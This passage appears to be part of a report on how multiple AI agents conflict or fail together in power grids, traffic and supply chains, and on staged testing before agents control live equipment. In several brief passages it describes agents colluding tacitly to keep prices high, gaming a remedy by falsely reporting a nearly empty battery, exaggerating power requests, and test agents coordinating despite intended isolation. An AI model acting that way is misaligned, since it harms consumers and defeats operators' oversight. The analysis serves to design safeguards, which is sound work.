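The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction removes this incentive too. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it won. The chargers' 1.0 MW would otherwise have gone to the depot, which values it at €150, so the chargers pay €150. The depot's 0.5 MW displaces nobody, so it pays nothing and has no reason to understate its request. The payments are harder to explain to a bus company, and the design gives little protection against bidders that act together.

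Bidding agents may act together without being instructed to. Li and colleagues describe two ways this could happen in electricity markets. The owners of solar panels and batteries might all subscribe to the same data service, which recommends the same profitable price to each of them. Or their agents might learn to keep prices high without communicating or making a formal agreement. Li and colleagues do not test either possibility, but a small calculation shows why the second is plausible.

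In this invented case, the utility buys 1 megawatt-hour of relief every evening from two companies that own batteries. Supplying it costs either company €50. Each company may ask €60, €90 or €100. The cheaper one gets the whole sale, and they split it if they tie. If both ask €100, each earns €25 an evening. A company that cuts its price to €90 earns €40 that evening. But if its rival responds by asking €60 every evening from then on, the company that cut its price can do no better than match €60 and earn €5 an evening.

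For a reinforcement learning agent, whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on γ, the discount factor it applies to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, keeping the price at €100 is worth 25 / (1 − 0.9) = €250, while undercutting is worth 40 + 0.9 × 5 / (1 − 0.9) = €85. Keeping the high price is better for any γ above about 0.43, and most agents have a γ much closer to 1.

This proves that collusion can be profitable, but learning agents won't necessarily find it. They would have to try the high price at the same time and notice that undercutting brings retaliation. The utility can make that less likely by attracting more sellers and by not publishing who bid what, since agents need to identify a rival to punish it. The regulator should still receive every bid so that it can compare prices with the sellers' costs and look for a price that collapses after a seller undercuts it and later recovers.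 That pattern may not be enough for a prosecution, because competition law mostly targets agreements, and these agents never made one. A price cap doesn't require proof of collusion, but a cap below €50 in this example would leave the utility with no sellers.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Conflicting orders are most dangerous when there is no time to discuss them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 airliner were both at 36,000 feet and approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. It detects other aircraft by their radio signals and can order the crew to climb or descend.

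The controller noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. According to Learmount in the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, the crew began to obey within seven seconds and was already descending when TCAS ordered a climb. The crew kept descending, and the controller then repeated the order to descend. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew followed an order from their own TCAS to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that order, killing all 71 people on board. These times come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

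The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under the TCAS instructions, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Under the controller's, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided.

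The controller also could not have known that TCAS had intervened. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew did not report TCAS's order to climb, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew had acted contrary to TCAS, but also that the regulations on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, Albright considers the blame placed on the crew unfair. Under American rules, pilots were to follow TCAS if it disagreed with a controller, but the international rules did not cover the question. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted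 with TCAS. Eleven people were seriously injured.

After Überlingen, the international rules changed to give TCAS priority. Pilots must follow its order to climb or descend even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. According to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the main exception is when the pilot has to put something more fundamental first, such as avoiding the ground.

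A TCAS order takes priority over a controller's instruction, even though the controller can see more of the traffic. According to the BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS is a "last line of defence", and the only procedure after it issues an order is to follow it. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their orders, so a crew that ignores one also makes the other crew's order unsafe. The controller is better at keeping aircraft apart in the preceding ten minutes, when there is time to consider the rest of the traffic.

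The same division would suit the district's power line. An arbiter can plan the evening, but if the line overheats, the utility's protective switch should open at once, whatever the plan. The arbiter then has to receive a message that the switch has opened, or it may keep allocating power that the line can no longer deliver, much as the controller kept ordering the Tupolev to descend.

A clear ranking would not have fixed everything that went wrong over Überlingen, because an overworked arbiter will see conflicts late under any set of rules. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated leaving one controller to work alone at night while the other rested.

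### A police officer at the junction

A ranking that everyone understands can also fail in practice. When a police officer directs traffic by hand, the officer's signals override the lights, and Waymo's robotaxis are supposed to obey the officer. On 19 November 2026 the company filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall, filed after California had barred the cars from its freeways, concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned junctions under manual control.

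The second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably no longer treated the junction as manually controlled once it lost sight of the officer, although the published accounts do not give that much detail. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

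The ranking was obvious in this case, unlike at Überlingen, where the crews had no common one. The difficulty was knowing how long an order lasted. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a lorry assumes the officer is still there. An agent needs an explicit rule that an order to stop stays in force until somebody ends it, even if the cameras lose sight of the person who gave it.

That rule can cause another form of deadlock, in which a car waits for an officer who has left. After a minute or so, the car could call a company employee, who could look through its cameras and decide what it should do. The car should not simply go back to obeying the traffic light.

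In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a commentary on the motoring site InsideEVs, Hogan also asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. A city could send the fleets a signed digital message whenever officers take over a junction, so that the cars would not have to judge a uniform. But officers often take over because something has suddenly gone wrong, and the message might arrive after they do, so the cars would still need to recognise hand signals. One cautious approach would be for the cars to obey anyone who signals them to stop, but require better evidence that the person has authority before going through a red light.

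Waymo has also had trouble with conflicting priorities inside a single agent. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) of NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars not to impede priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car yielding to the bus could classify itself as impeding the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

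Both instructions were meant to help the school bus, and each is reasonable alone. A strict ranking would have put the duty to stay stopped first, but correcting the problem has been harder than that suggests. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a similar problem. Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Engineers who test a ranking therefore need scenes in which two of its rules apply at once. A test with only a school bus, or only a hazard in the next lane, would have missed the conflict.

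### Contradictory warnings

Suppose the city's flood-warning agent estimates a 10% chance of a flood tonight, while a private weather company's agent estimates 40% and sends an alert to everyone who has its app. Some residents of River Road pack their cars. Others check the city's website, find no warning and go to bed.

Emergency managers try to avoid this by having a single authoritative voice, a public body that issues the official warning for everyone else to pass on unchanged. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, promotes this role for national weather services. People who receive conflicting advice may spend the first hour deciding which source to believe. A single voice also makes one body accountable for both missed floods and false alarms.

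Software needs the same arrangement in machine-readable form. In the district, an official warning would carry the city's digital signature, its issue and expiry times, and the area it covers. The signal and taxi agents would act on a valid warning and ignore one that had expired or been altered.

The principle may suppress a correct forecast when the official source is wrong. This objection is serious because new forecasting agents sometimes outperform established ones, as Google's flood model did. A city that relied only on its own agent could lose several days of warning.

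The city can reduce the risk by restricting who issues instructions but not who makes forecasts. The weather company could still publish its 40% forecast, but only the city could tell people to leave. The company could also send its forecast directly to the duty officer, who would have to accept or reject it within fifteen minutes and record the reason. If the officer missed the deadline, the case would go to a more senior official.

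The officer also needs some way to judge the disagreement. Averaging the two forecasts gives 25%, which is above the 20% threshold the city might use, but the officer has no particular reason to trust both equally. Past disagreements are better evidence. If the company's forecast was above the threshold and the city's below it on 50 earlier occasions, and floods followed 12 times, the chance of a flood is about 24%, and the officer should issue a warning. If floods followed only 3 times, the chance is 6%, and the officer should not. A new forecasting agent has no such record, and a record is little help in judging the risk of a flood larger than any in it. Agents that agree can also be wrong, since two that rely on the same broken river gauge will make the same mistake.

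Road closures allow a more permissive rule because they cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. If a taxi's cameras detect water on River Road, its report could close the road to all the fleets for ten minutes while the city checks. Only the city could extend the closure, or reopen a road that it had closed itself. A false report would then delay some drivers by ten minutes, while a correct one would close the road before the official forecast was updated.

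## How agents that work separately can fail together

Rules for settling conflicts help only when agents have incompatible objectives. Agents can also cause harm together without any such conflict, as the two taxi fleets did when they jammed River Road.

Agents that work separately can fail together in four ways. They can act at the same moment, magnify each other's reactions, slow everyone down by each taking the quickest route, or share a flaw that makes them all go wrong on the same input.

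### Synchronisation

Suppose an electricity company cuts its price at 11 p.m., and 10,000 car chargers are set to start when the cheap rate begins. Each draws 7 kW, so demand jumps by 70 MW almost at once. If the chargers spread their starts evenly over an hour, demand rises by only about 1.2 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to increase their output.

Spreading out the start times slows the rise in demand but doesn't necessarily lower the peak. If every car needs three hours of charging, a one-hour spread still leaves all 10,000 drawing power at midnight, and demand reaches 70 MW. Spreading the starts over six hours would halve the peak, because only 5,000 cars would be charging at any moment. The one-hour spread is enough if the grid can supply 70 MW but not instantly, while a local line that can't carry 70 MW needs the six-hour spread.

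Synchronisation requires a shared trigger, such as a price, a clock time or a warning that reaches every agent at once, but the agents don't have to communicate. The effect can also repeat. If the price adjusts to demand every five minutes, the jump in demand raises the price, all the chargers stop, the price falls and they all start again.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Until 2011, Germany's technical rules gave inverters on low-voltage lines a shared trigger, requiring them to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). This was sensible for one house, since a high frequency means too much supply, and disconnecting a generator reduces that supply.

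By 2011 there were too many solar panels for the shutdown rule to be safe. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys. On a sunny day, about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could have shut down abruptly at 50.2 Hz. The reserve for the whole connected European grid could replace only 3 GW. A modest surplus of power could have turned into a shortage within moments, and possibly a blackout.

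*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed new settings. The work would take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Most systems needed a technician's visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only on much larger ones.

*Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2012), an ordinance on grid stability, required the work. Technicians were to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. If an older low-voltage inverter could not do that, they set it to switch off at one of 16 frequencies between 50.25 and 51 Hz, spreading these evenly over the affected capacity in each grid zone. If all 9 GW had used these frequencies, each step would have removed about 0.56 GW, less than a fifth of the reserve. These inverters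 also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that they did not switch on and off repeatedly.

No owner had done anything wrong or could have solved the problem alone, so the ordinance made the local network operators responsible for the retrofits, required owners to let technicians in, and allowed the operators to recover half of the extra cost through network charges. pv magazine (2014) reported that 200,000 systems had been retrofitted by August of that year. It also described delays, which Germany's Renewable Energies Agency attributed to the number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

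Another study had found a similar fault at low frequency. If the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, wind farms and other small plants totalling 27 GW would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. According to BMWi, about 21,000 facilities needed new settings. Since 2018, European rules have required solar inverters to respond in stages. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on Germany's energy transition, reports that this has helped to steady the frequency in practice.

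Engineers could find the German fault by calculation, because the setting was in a published rule and they could work out its combined effect from the number of panels. An operator can use its register in the same way, by listing what triggers each agent and adding up the megawatts that respond to each trigger. For agents the operator can't inspect, a sudden step in demand is the warning sign, like the home batteries' 2 MW jump.

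The usual remedies are the ones Germany used, staggered thresholds and gradual responses, plus random delays. The delays must differ between devices. If 10,000 copies of one program generate their "random" delay from the same starting number, they will all wait the same amount of time.

### Amplification

Families use nappies at a fairly steady rate, but executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shops' orders for Pampers varied considerably. Wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues.

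Forecasting and delivery delays are enough to make a shop's orders rise more than its sales. Suppose a shop forecasts demand by averaging its last four days of sales, and keeps enough stock on hand or on order to cover a two-day delivery time. Customers normally buy 100 boxes a day, but one day they buy 120. The shop orders 120 to replace them. Its average has also risen by 5 boxes a day, so it orders 10 more to cover two days at the higher rate, for a total of 130.

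The wholesaler follows the same rule but sees only the shop's order, so it treats 130 as demand and orders 145 from the manufacturer, which then orders 167.5 boxes' worth of material. Four days later, the busy day drops out of the shop's average, and the process runs in reverse.

| Stage | Usual daily amount | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Shop's orders | 100 | 130 | 90 |
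| Wholesaler's orders | 100 | 145 | 70 |
| Manufacturer's orders | 100 | 167.5 | 32.5 |

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by the same four researchers, measures the effect with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If L is the delivery time and p is the number of periods in the average, the shop's order equals (1 + L/p) times its latest sales, minus L/p times the sales that have just dropped out of the average. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

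(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 4, the result is 2.5. This is a minimum, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors will vary its orders more.

Applying the rule exactly at all three stages gives a factor of about 24. A typical swing is multiplied by the square root of that, so a swing of 10 boxes in the shop becomes about 49 at the far end. Multiplying 2.5 by itself over three stages gives only about 15.6, because it assumes that the orders reaching each stage are independent from day to day. In this example they are not, since the shop's order of 130 always leads to one of 90 four days later.

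By the same formula, halving the delivery time or doubling the averaging period reduces the figure for one stage from 2.5 to about 1.6, although a longer average responds more slowly to real changes in demand. If the shop shares its sales data, the manufacturer can use actual sales to forecast demand over the full six days of delay, and the final figure falls from 24 to 8.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that sharing data on customer demand reduces the effect but cannot remove it.

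A company can check whether it amplifies swings in demand by dividing the variance of its orders by the variance of its sales. A ratio above 1 means its orders vary more than its sales. If the ratio rises from one company to the next, the whole chain is magnifying the swings.

### Language-model agents in supply chains

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. They order stock from each other without talking, and pay for both surplus stock and unfilled orders. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and ran the same 25-week game 30 times.

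The best model, Qwen-3 4B, cut costs by 77% compared with teams of students. But its orders varied from run to run, most of all at the factory end. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the variation came from the agents themselves.

Long and colleagues tried several remedies, including a spending cap, which stopped any agent from overreacting with a huge order. They also trained one shared model on the experience of all four stages.

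| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training, no cap | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training a separate model for each stage, on that stage's costs alone, made the chain perform worse than leaving the models untrained. This is worrying because separate companies would probably train their agents that way. Long and colleagues attribute the better results of their successful version to coordinated learning, but that version also scored each decision on its own stage's later costs. Pooling the agents' experience may therefore have mattered more than giving them a common goal.

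Telling every agent what customers were currently buying reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that sharing information improved coordination between language-model agents. But in Long and colleagues' experiments, giving agents details such as the stock already in transit often made the swings worse.

### A storm warning that raised costs

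Newer models may handle ordinary demand better but still react badly to a warning. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain in which an importer buys from an overseas factory through a port and supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. In normal weather, orders from all four models they tested varied less than customer demand.

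In the storm scenario, every agent learned on day 11 that the port had a 50% chance of closing on day 17. On day 15, that chance changed to 70% or 30%. A closure would cut off the importer for three days, but the wholesaler and retailer could keep buying while the importer had stock. Under the best simple rule, therefore, only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortage.

| Who placed the orders | Extra orders over days 11 to 15, in runs where the day 15 update was 70% (1 = a rule covering the expected shortage) | Cost in normal weather | Change in expected cost from having warnings |
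|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule | 0.5 | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 1,051 | +169 |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, since Joo and colleagues tested only ten patterns of demand. Opus and Sonnet did worse on all ten when they had the warning. No model saved money on average, even when the port did close.

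This case combined synchronisation and amplification. The warning reached all four companies at once, and in the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains the retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's orders drained the importer's stock just before the importer's supply stopped, and the importer's unfilled orders roughly tripled. The Sonnet agents also took little account of goods already on their way, so they kept ordering during the closure.

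A similar rush could happen in the invented district if a flood warning reached the cold store's agent and all its customers' agents at the same time. Joo and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent orders less when more stock is already on its way, and including false alarms in any test, because these caused 44% to 90% of the losses. A warning could also specify who needs to stock up, though the models in this experiment already had a description of where the port was.

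### Selfish routing

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey slower. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour cross a town by one of two routes, each with a narrow bridge and a wide road. The wide road always takes 22 minutes, and a bridge takes n/100 minutes when n vehicles an hour use it. The northern route crosses its bridge first, while the southern route crosses its bridge last. The traffic splits evenly, so each bridge takes 10 minutes and each trip takes 32.

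The town then opens a one-minute link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges in 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 minutes, so others follow. Eventually all 2,000 vehicles cross both bridges, which now take 20 minutes each, and the trip takes 41 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back, because one bridge and a wide road would take 42 minutes.

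Everyone has lost nine minutes, although each driver picked the fastest route available. This happens because drivers consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. When a bridge carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, one more vehicle delays each of the others by 0.01 minutes, or 20 minutes in total. A driver who crosses both bridges therefore delays other people by a total of 40 minutes.

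Good evidence from real streets is harder to find than one would expect from the arithmetic. In a much-cited case, New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic reportedly improved. But the closure lasted only one Sunday, and some people may have stayed at home.

Routing agents can make the problem worse by finding the link faster and more reliably than people do. A signal agent that gives more green time to the busiest road would then reward vehicles for crowding onto it. Fleet size also matters, because a company has a reason to count only the delay that falls on its own cars. If its cars make up 10% of the traffic, that is 10% of the delay it causes.

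One warning sign is that journeys get faster when a road closes for repairs. A city that suspects a road is slowing traffic could close it on randomly chosen days and compare journey times across the whole network, including side streets.

If the link proves harmful, the city can close it, charge for it, or require the fleets to include the delay they cause others in their own objectives. Under that requirement, about 100 of the 2,000 vehicles would use the link and the average trip would again take about 32 minutes. The requirement has to cover most of the traffic, because if one small fleet stays off the link while everyone else keeps using it, its passengers will arrive later.

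### Shared weaknesses

Copies of one model contain the same numerical settings, so an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause the same error in the rest. Suppose three programs check cameras on River Road, and each misses one flood in 20. All three will miss only one flood in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but they could all miss one in 20 if they are copies of a model that misclassifies smooth water as wet tarmac.

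Averaging has the same limit. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance by 18%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by only 19.8%.

Long and colleagues found something similar when they asked the same model for each order many times and used the most common answer. Sampling ten or even a hundred answers per order did not make the chain more stable. They think this is because the model makes systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, and tends to repeat them in each new answer.

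Waymo's recalls in November 2026 appeared to cover its whole fleet because cars with the same software have the same fault. A common supplier can also create a shared weakness in equipment that runs no AI model. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's information-security office warned that a new solar law could leave the power supply open to Chinese interference, since China makes many of the inverters.

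Operators can look for shared weaknesses by counting how many agents in the register depend on the same model, supplier or data source. They can also compare the agents' mistakes. If two agents each fail on 2% of cases and their failures are independent, both should fail on about 4 cases in 10,000. If both fail on 100 in 10,000, they probably have something in common, or some of the cases are hard for any agent.

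Using a variety of systems can reduce the risk of shared failures, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake. In the typhoon experiment, OpenAI's Sol and two Claude models from Anthropic all ordered too much. A better backup for a language model may be one that works differently, such as a water sensor or a fixed ordering rule. Variety also costs money because the operator has to maintain more systems and test more combinations.

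### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides multi-agent failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

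Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict helps an operator choose a remedy. Agents that miscoordinate may need only better information or a common convention, because none of them gains from the failure. Agents in conflict need a rule, a price or a penalty, because at least one of them would lose by behaving better.

| Mechanism | Where it falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | Usually miscoordination | No inverter owner gained from disconnecting at the same moment as the others |
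| Amplification | Miscoordination in the beer game, often conflict between real companies | The game's players share one total cost, but a real company may hoard stock at its customers' expense |
| Selfish routing | Conflict | Each driver gains by using the link, whatever the others do |
| Shared weaknesses | None of the three by itself | The agents' goals may be compatible, but they all make the same mistake |

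Hammond and colleagues place correlated failures among similar agents under network effects, in which a small change to some agents or their connections greatly alters how the whole group behaves. Network effects are one of seven risk factors that can lead to the three kinds of failure. The chargers are a less clear case than the inverters, because if every owner wants the first cheap hour, their interests conflict when they are asked to take turns. A random delay may annoy the owners who get the longest wait.

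None of the four mechanisms requires collusion, but agents can also cooperate in unwanted ways, including outside markets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, test agents coordinated with one another even though the company had meant to keep them isolated. An operator should therefore verify that agents are actually separate before relying on them to check each other's work.

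### What learning agents add to old failures

A sceptical engineer could argue that these failures are not new. The German inverters followed a fixed rule, people ordered the nappies, and Braess was writing about human drivers. On this view, operators already have the remedies and don't need special rules for AI.

There is good evidence for the objection. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) compared three small language models with a textbook ordering rule in a simulated chain of four companies. Even without a disruption, the textbook rule made orders at the last company vary about 41 times as much as customer demand. With GPT-6 Luna, they varied 13 times as much, though the other two models did worse than the rule. Replacing old software with a language model could therefore make orders in a supply chain vary less.

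However, learning agents make these failures harder to predict. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but when Amar reran identical games with GPT-6 Luna, the figure for the last company went from 8 in one run to 134 in the next. The pilot was small, with three patterns of demand and 12 rounds a game, but it shows that one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

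Learned habits are also harder to inspect. Engineers could look up the 50.2 Hz threshold in a rule, but a charging agent that has learned to start at a certain price may have no line in its software that specifies that price. Joo and colleagues had to estimate their agents' habits statistically from thousands of orders.

Language models also respond to more triggers than conventional ordering rules, which can respond to a typhoon warning only if somebody turns it into a number. A language model can react to any text it receives, including a news story or a rumour, so an operator's register will never list every trigger for these agents.

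An agent that keeps learning can learn to get around a remedy, just as it can learn to exaggerate its requests for power. If the city gives each charger a random delay but exempts nearly empty batteries, an agent may learn to falsely report that a battery is nearly empty. The delay would be safer in a part of the charger that the agent can't change.

German technicians needed years to visit their inverters, but a vendor can update every copy of an agent overnight. The update could fix a fault in every copy or introduce a new one. Vendors can limit the damage by updating a tenth of the agents first and waiting until those have run through a cold evening or a busy Monday, because some faults appear only under heavy demand.

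## Testing agents before they control live equipment

An operator can limit the damage from a faulty version by updating a tenth of the agents first, but those agents are already controlling real equipment. The operator can find many faults earlier by giving a new agent authority in stages and deciding beforehand what evidence is needed to move it to the next stage.

Suppose the utility in the invented district wants a software agent to act as the arbiter for its power line. Every five minutes, the agent would decide how much power the bus depot, car chargers, cold store and home batteries may draw. It fails if a decision would overload the line or leave the buses uncharged at 5 a.m. The utility would keep its present method, a fixed priority list, as the fallback, a simpler method that takes over if the agent stops.

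### Five stages of approval

The utility could use these stages. The exact thresholds are its own choice.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a software copy of the line, with the other agents present | No failure in any agreed scenario | A failure, or a simulator that does not match past measurements |
| Silent running | Makes decisions from live data that nobody carries out | 30,000 decisions without a failure, some of them on cold evenings | Any decision that would have been a failure |
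| Advice | Makes recommendations; staff decide and act | Better results than the priority list, and staff who catch 19 of 20 planted errors | An unsafe recommendation, or staff who miss too many errors |
| Action with approval | Prepares commands that take effect when a person approves them | Three months in which equipment responds as predicted, and a successful practice switch to the fallback | An unexpected response, or staff who approve commands without reading them |
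| Action within hard limits | Acts alone inside fixed limits | A yearly review to keep this authority | A broken limit, a drop in performance or a new software version |

If an agent makes an unsafe decision at any stage, it should go back to simulation, where engineers can look for the cause without risking equipment. If the staff's checking was at fault, returning the agent to the advice stage and training the staff may be enough.

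*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, recommends testing in stages. Operators start on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations allow quick changes, then move to more realistic systems with real hardware connected, and only then to the live system. Real hardware matters because a simulator may model a bus charger as cutting its power instantly when the actual charger takes 40 seconds.

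The utility also needs to test the simulator. It can feed in last winter's demand, run the old priority list and compare the simulated load with the meter readings. If the simulator is wrong by 0.5 MW at the evening peak, an agent that stays 0.3 MW below the limit in simulation could still overload the real line.

Silent running exposes problems with live data, such as late readings, dead sensors and a bus timetable that changes on public holidays. But because nobody carries out the tested agent's decisions, the other agents never react to them. If the charging company's agent would respond to a smaller allowance by exaggerating its next request, months of silent running would not reveal it.

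At the advice stage, the utility tests whether its staff can recognise a bad recommendation. The share of recommendations they accept reveals little about this, because staff who accept 99% may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading. The utility can tell which by planting errors in a training copy of the system and seeing whether staff catch them. RTE, the French grid company, also plans to study the people who use its agents. Picault and Goubet describe separate tests of the simulation tools without an agent, of the agents' complete studies, and of how useful and understandable engineers find the results.

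Alarms can make the staff's job harder. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. If one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, an alarm that catches every unsafe one but also flags 2% of the safe ones will produce about 20 false alarms for each real one.

Requiring approval for every command can also overload people. The arbiter makes 288 decisions a day, and spending two minutes checking each one would take more than nine hours. Staff could instead approve a plan for the whole evening, and the agent would request approval again only to depart from it by more than 0.5 MW. If nobody answered in time, the priority list would apply.

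The utility may decide never to let the agent act alone. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. If the utility goes ahead, it could begin on mild nights, when staff would have hours to correct a mistake before the buses leave. CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to control without AI. For example, the priority list could take over whenever the line carries more than 7.6 MW for a minute, as measured by a sensor the agent does not use.

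### Testing the agents together

The simulation has to include the other agents. The two taxi fleets' routing agents would each have passed a test alone, but together they jammed River Road. Some owners will refuse to supply a copy of their software, in which case engineers can write stand-ins that behave in several ways, such as requesting the power they need, requesting more than they need or not replying.

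Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If each of the other eight agents can be in one of three states (normal, at its extreme or halted), there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, before counting changes in weather or demand. A common shortcut is to choose tests so that every pair of agents appears in every pair of states at least once. With 28 pairs of agents and nine pairs of states for each, there are 252 cases to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

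This shortcut can miss faults that appear only when three agents interact. On a winter evening with 5 MW to spare, no two of the large users can overload the line, because even the depot's 3 MW and the chargers' 2 MW just fit. Adding the cold store brings the total to 5.5 MW. Tests that cover only pairs might never make the arbiter ration power, which is its purpose. The utility should use the register to find every group of agents that shares a piece of equipment, and test each group with all its members at their extremes.

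Engineers who can't test every combination of agents also need a way to pick the most dangerous ones. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with pairs of failed power lines instead of pairs of agents. Their test network had 1,035 possible pairs, and each method could check only 80. They counted how many of the 20 worst pairs each method found.

| Method of choosing 80 pairs | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
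|---|---|
| Most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Approximate estimate of stress after the failure | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Lines at the best-connected points first | 0% |

The simplest measure of stress did best, and a more elaborate estimate did no better than chance. The utility could similarly start with the combinations that bring equipment closest to its limits. Before relying on this rule, it should try it on a model small enough to test completely. It should also keep some of the budget for random tests in case the rule misses a kind of failure.

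### How many clean trials are enough?

An agent that has never failed may simply not have run for long enough. If p is the chance of failure at each decision, the chance of n clean independent decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the arbiter makes n test decisions without a failure, the utility can be 95% confident that the arbiter's failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the arbiter fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, the utility therefore needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure, which takes 104 days at one decision every five minutes.

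Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure about every 35 days. That may be acceptable if a failure delays some car charging, but not if it cuts power to a street. One failure during a trial of n decisions raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need roughly 47,000 decisions, or 165 days, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, they have to start counting again.

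### Storms, copies and updates

The calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but a hundred decisions on one mild night are almost the same test repeated. If the utility counts each day as a single trial, 104 clean days show only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3% of days.

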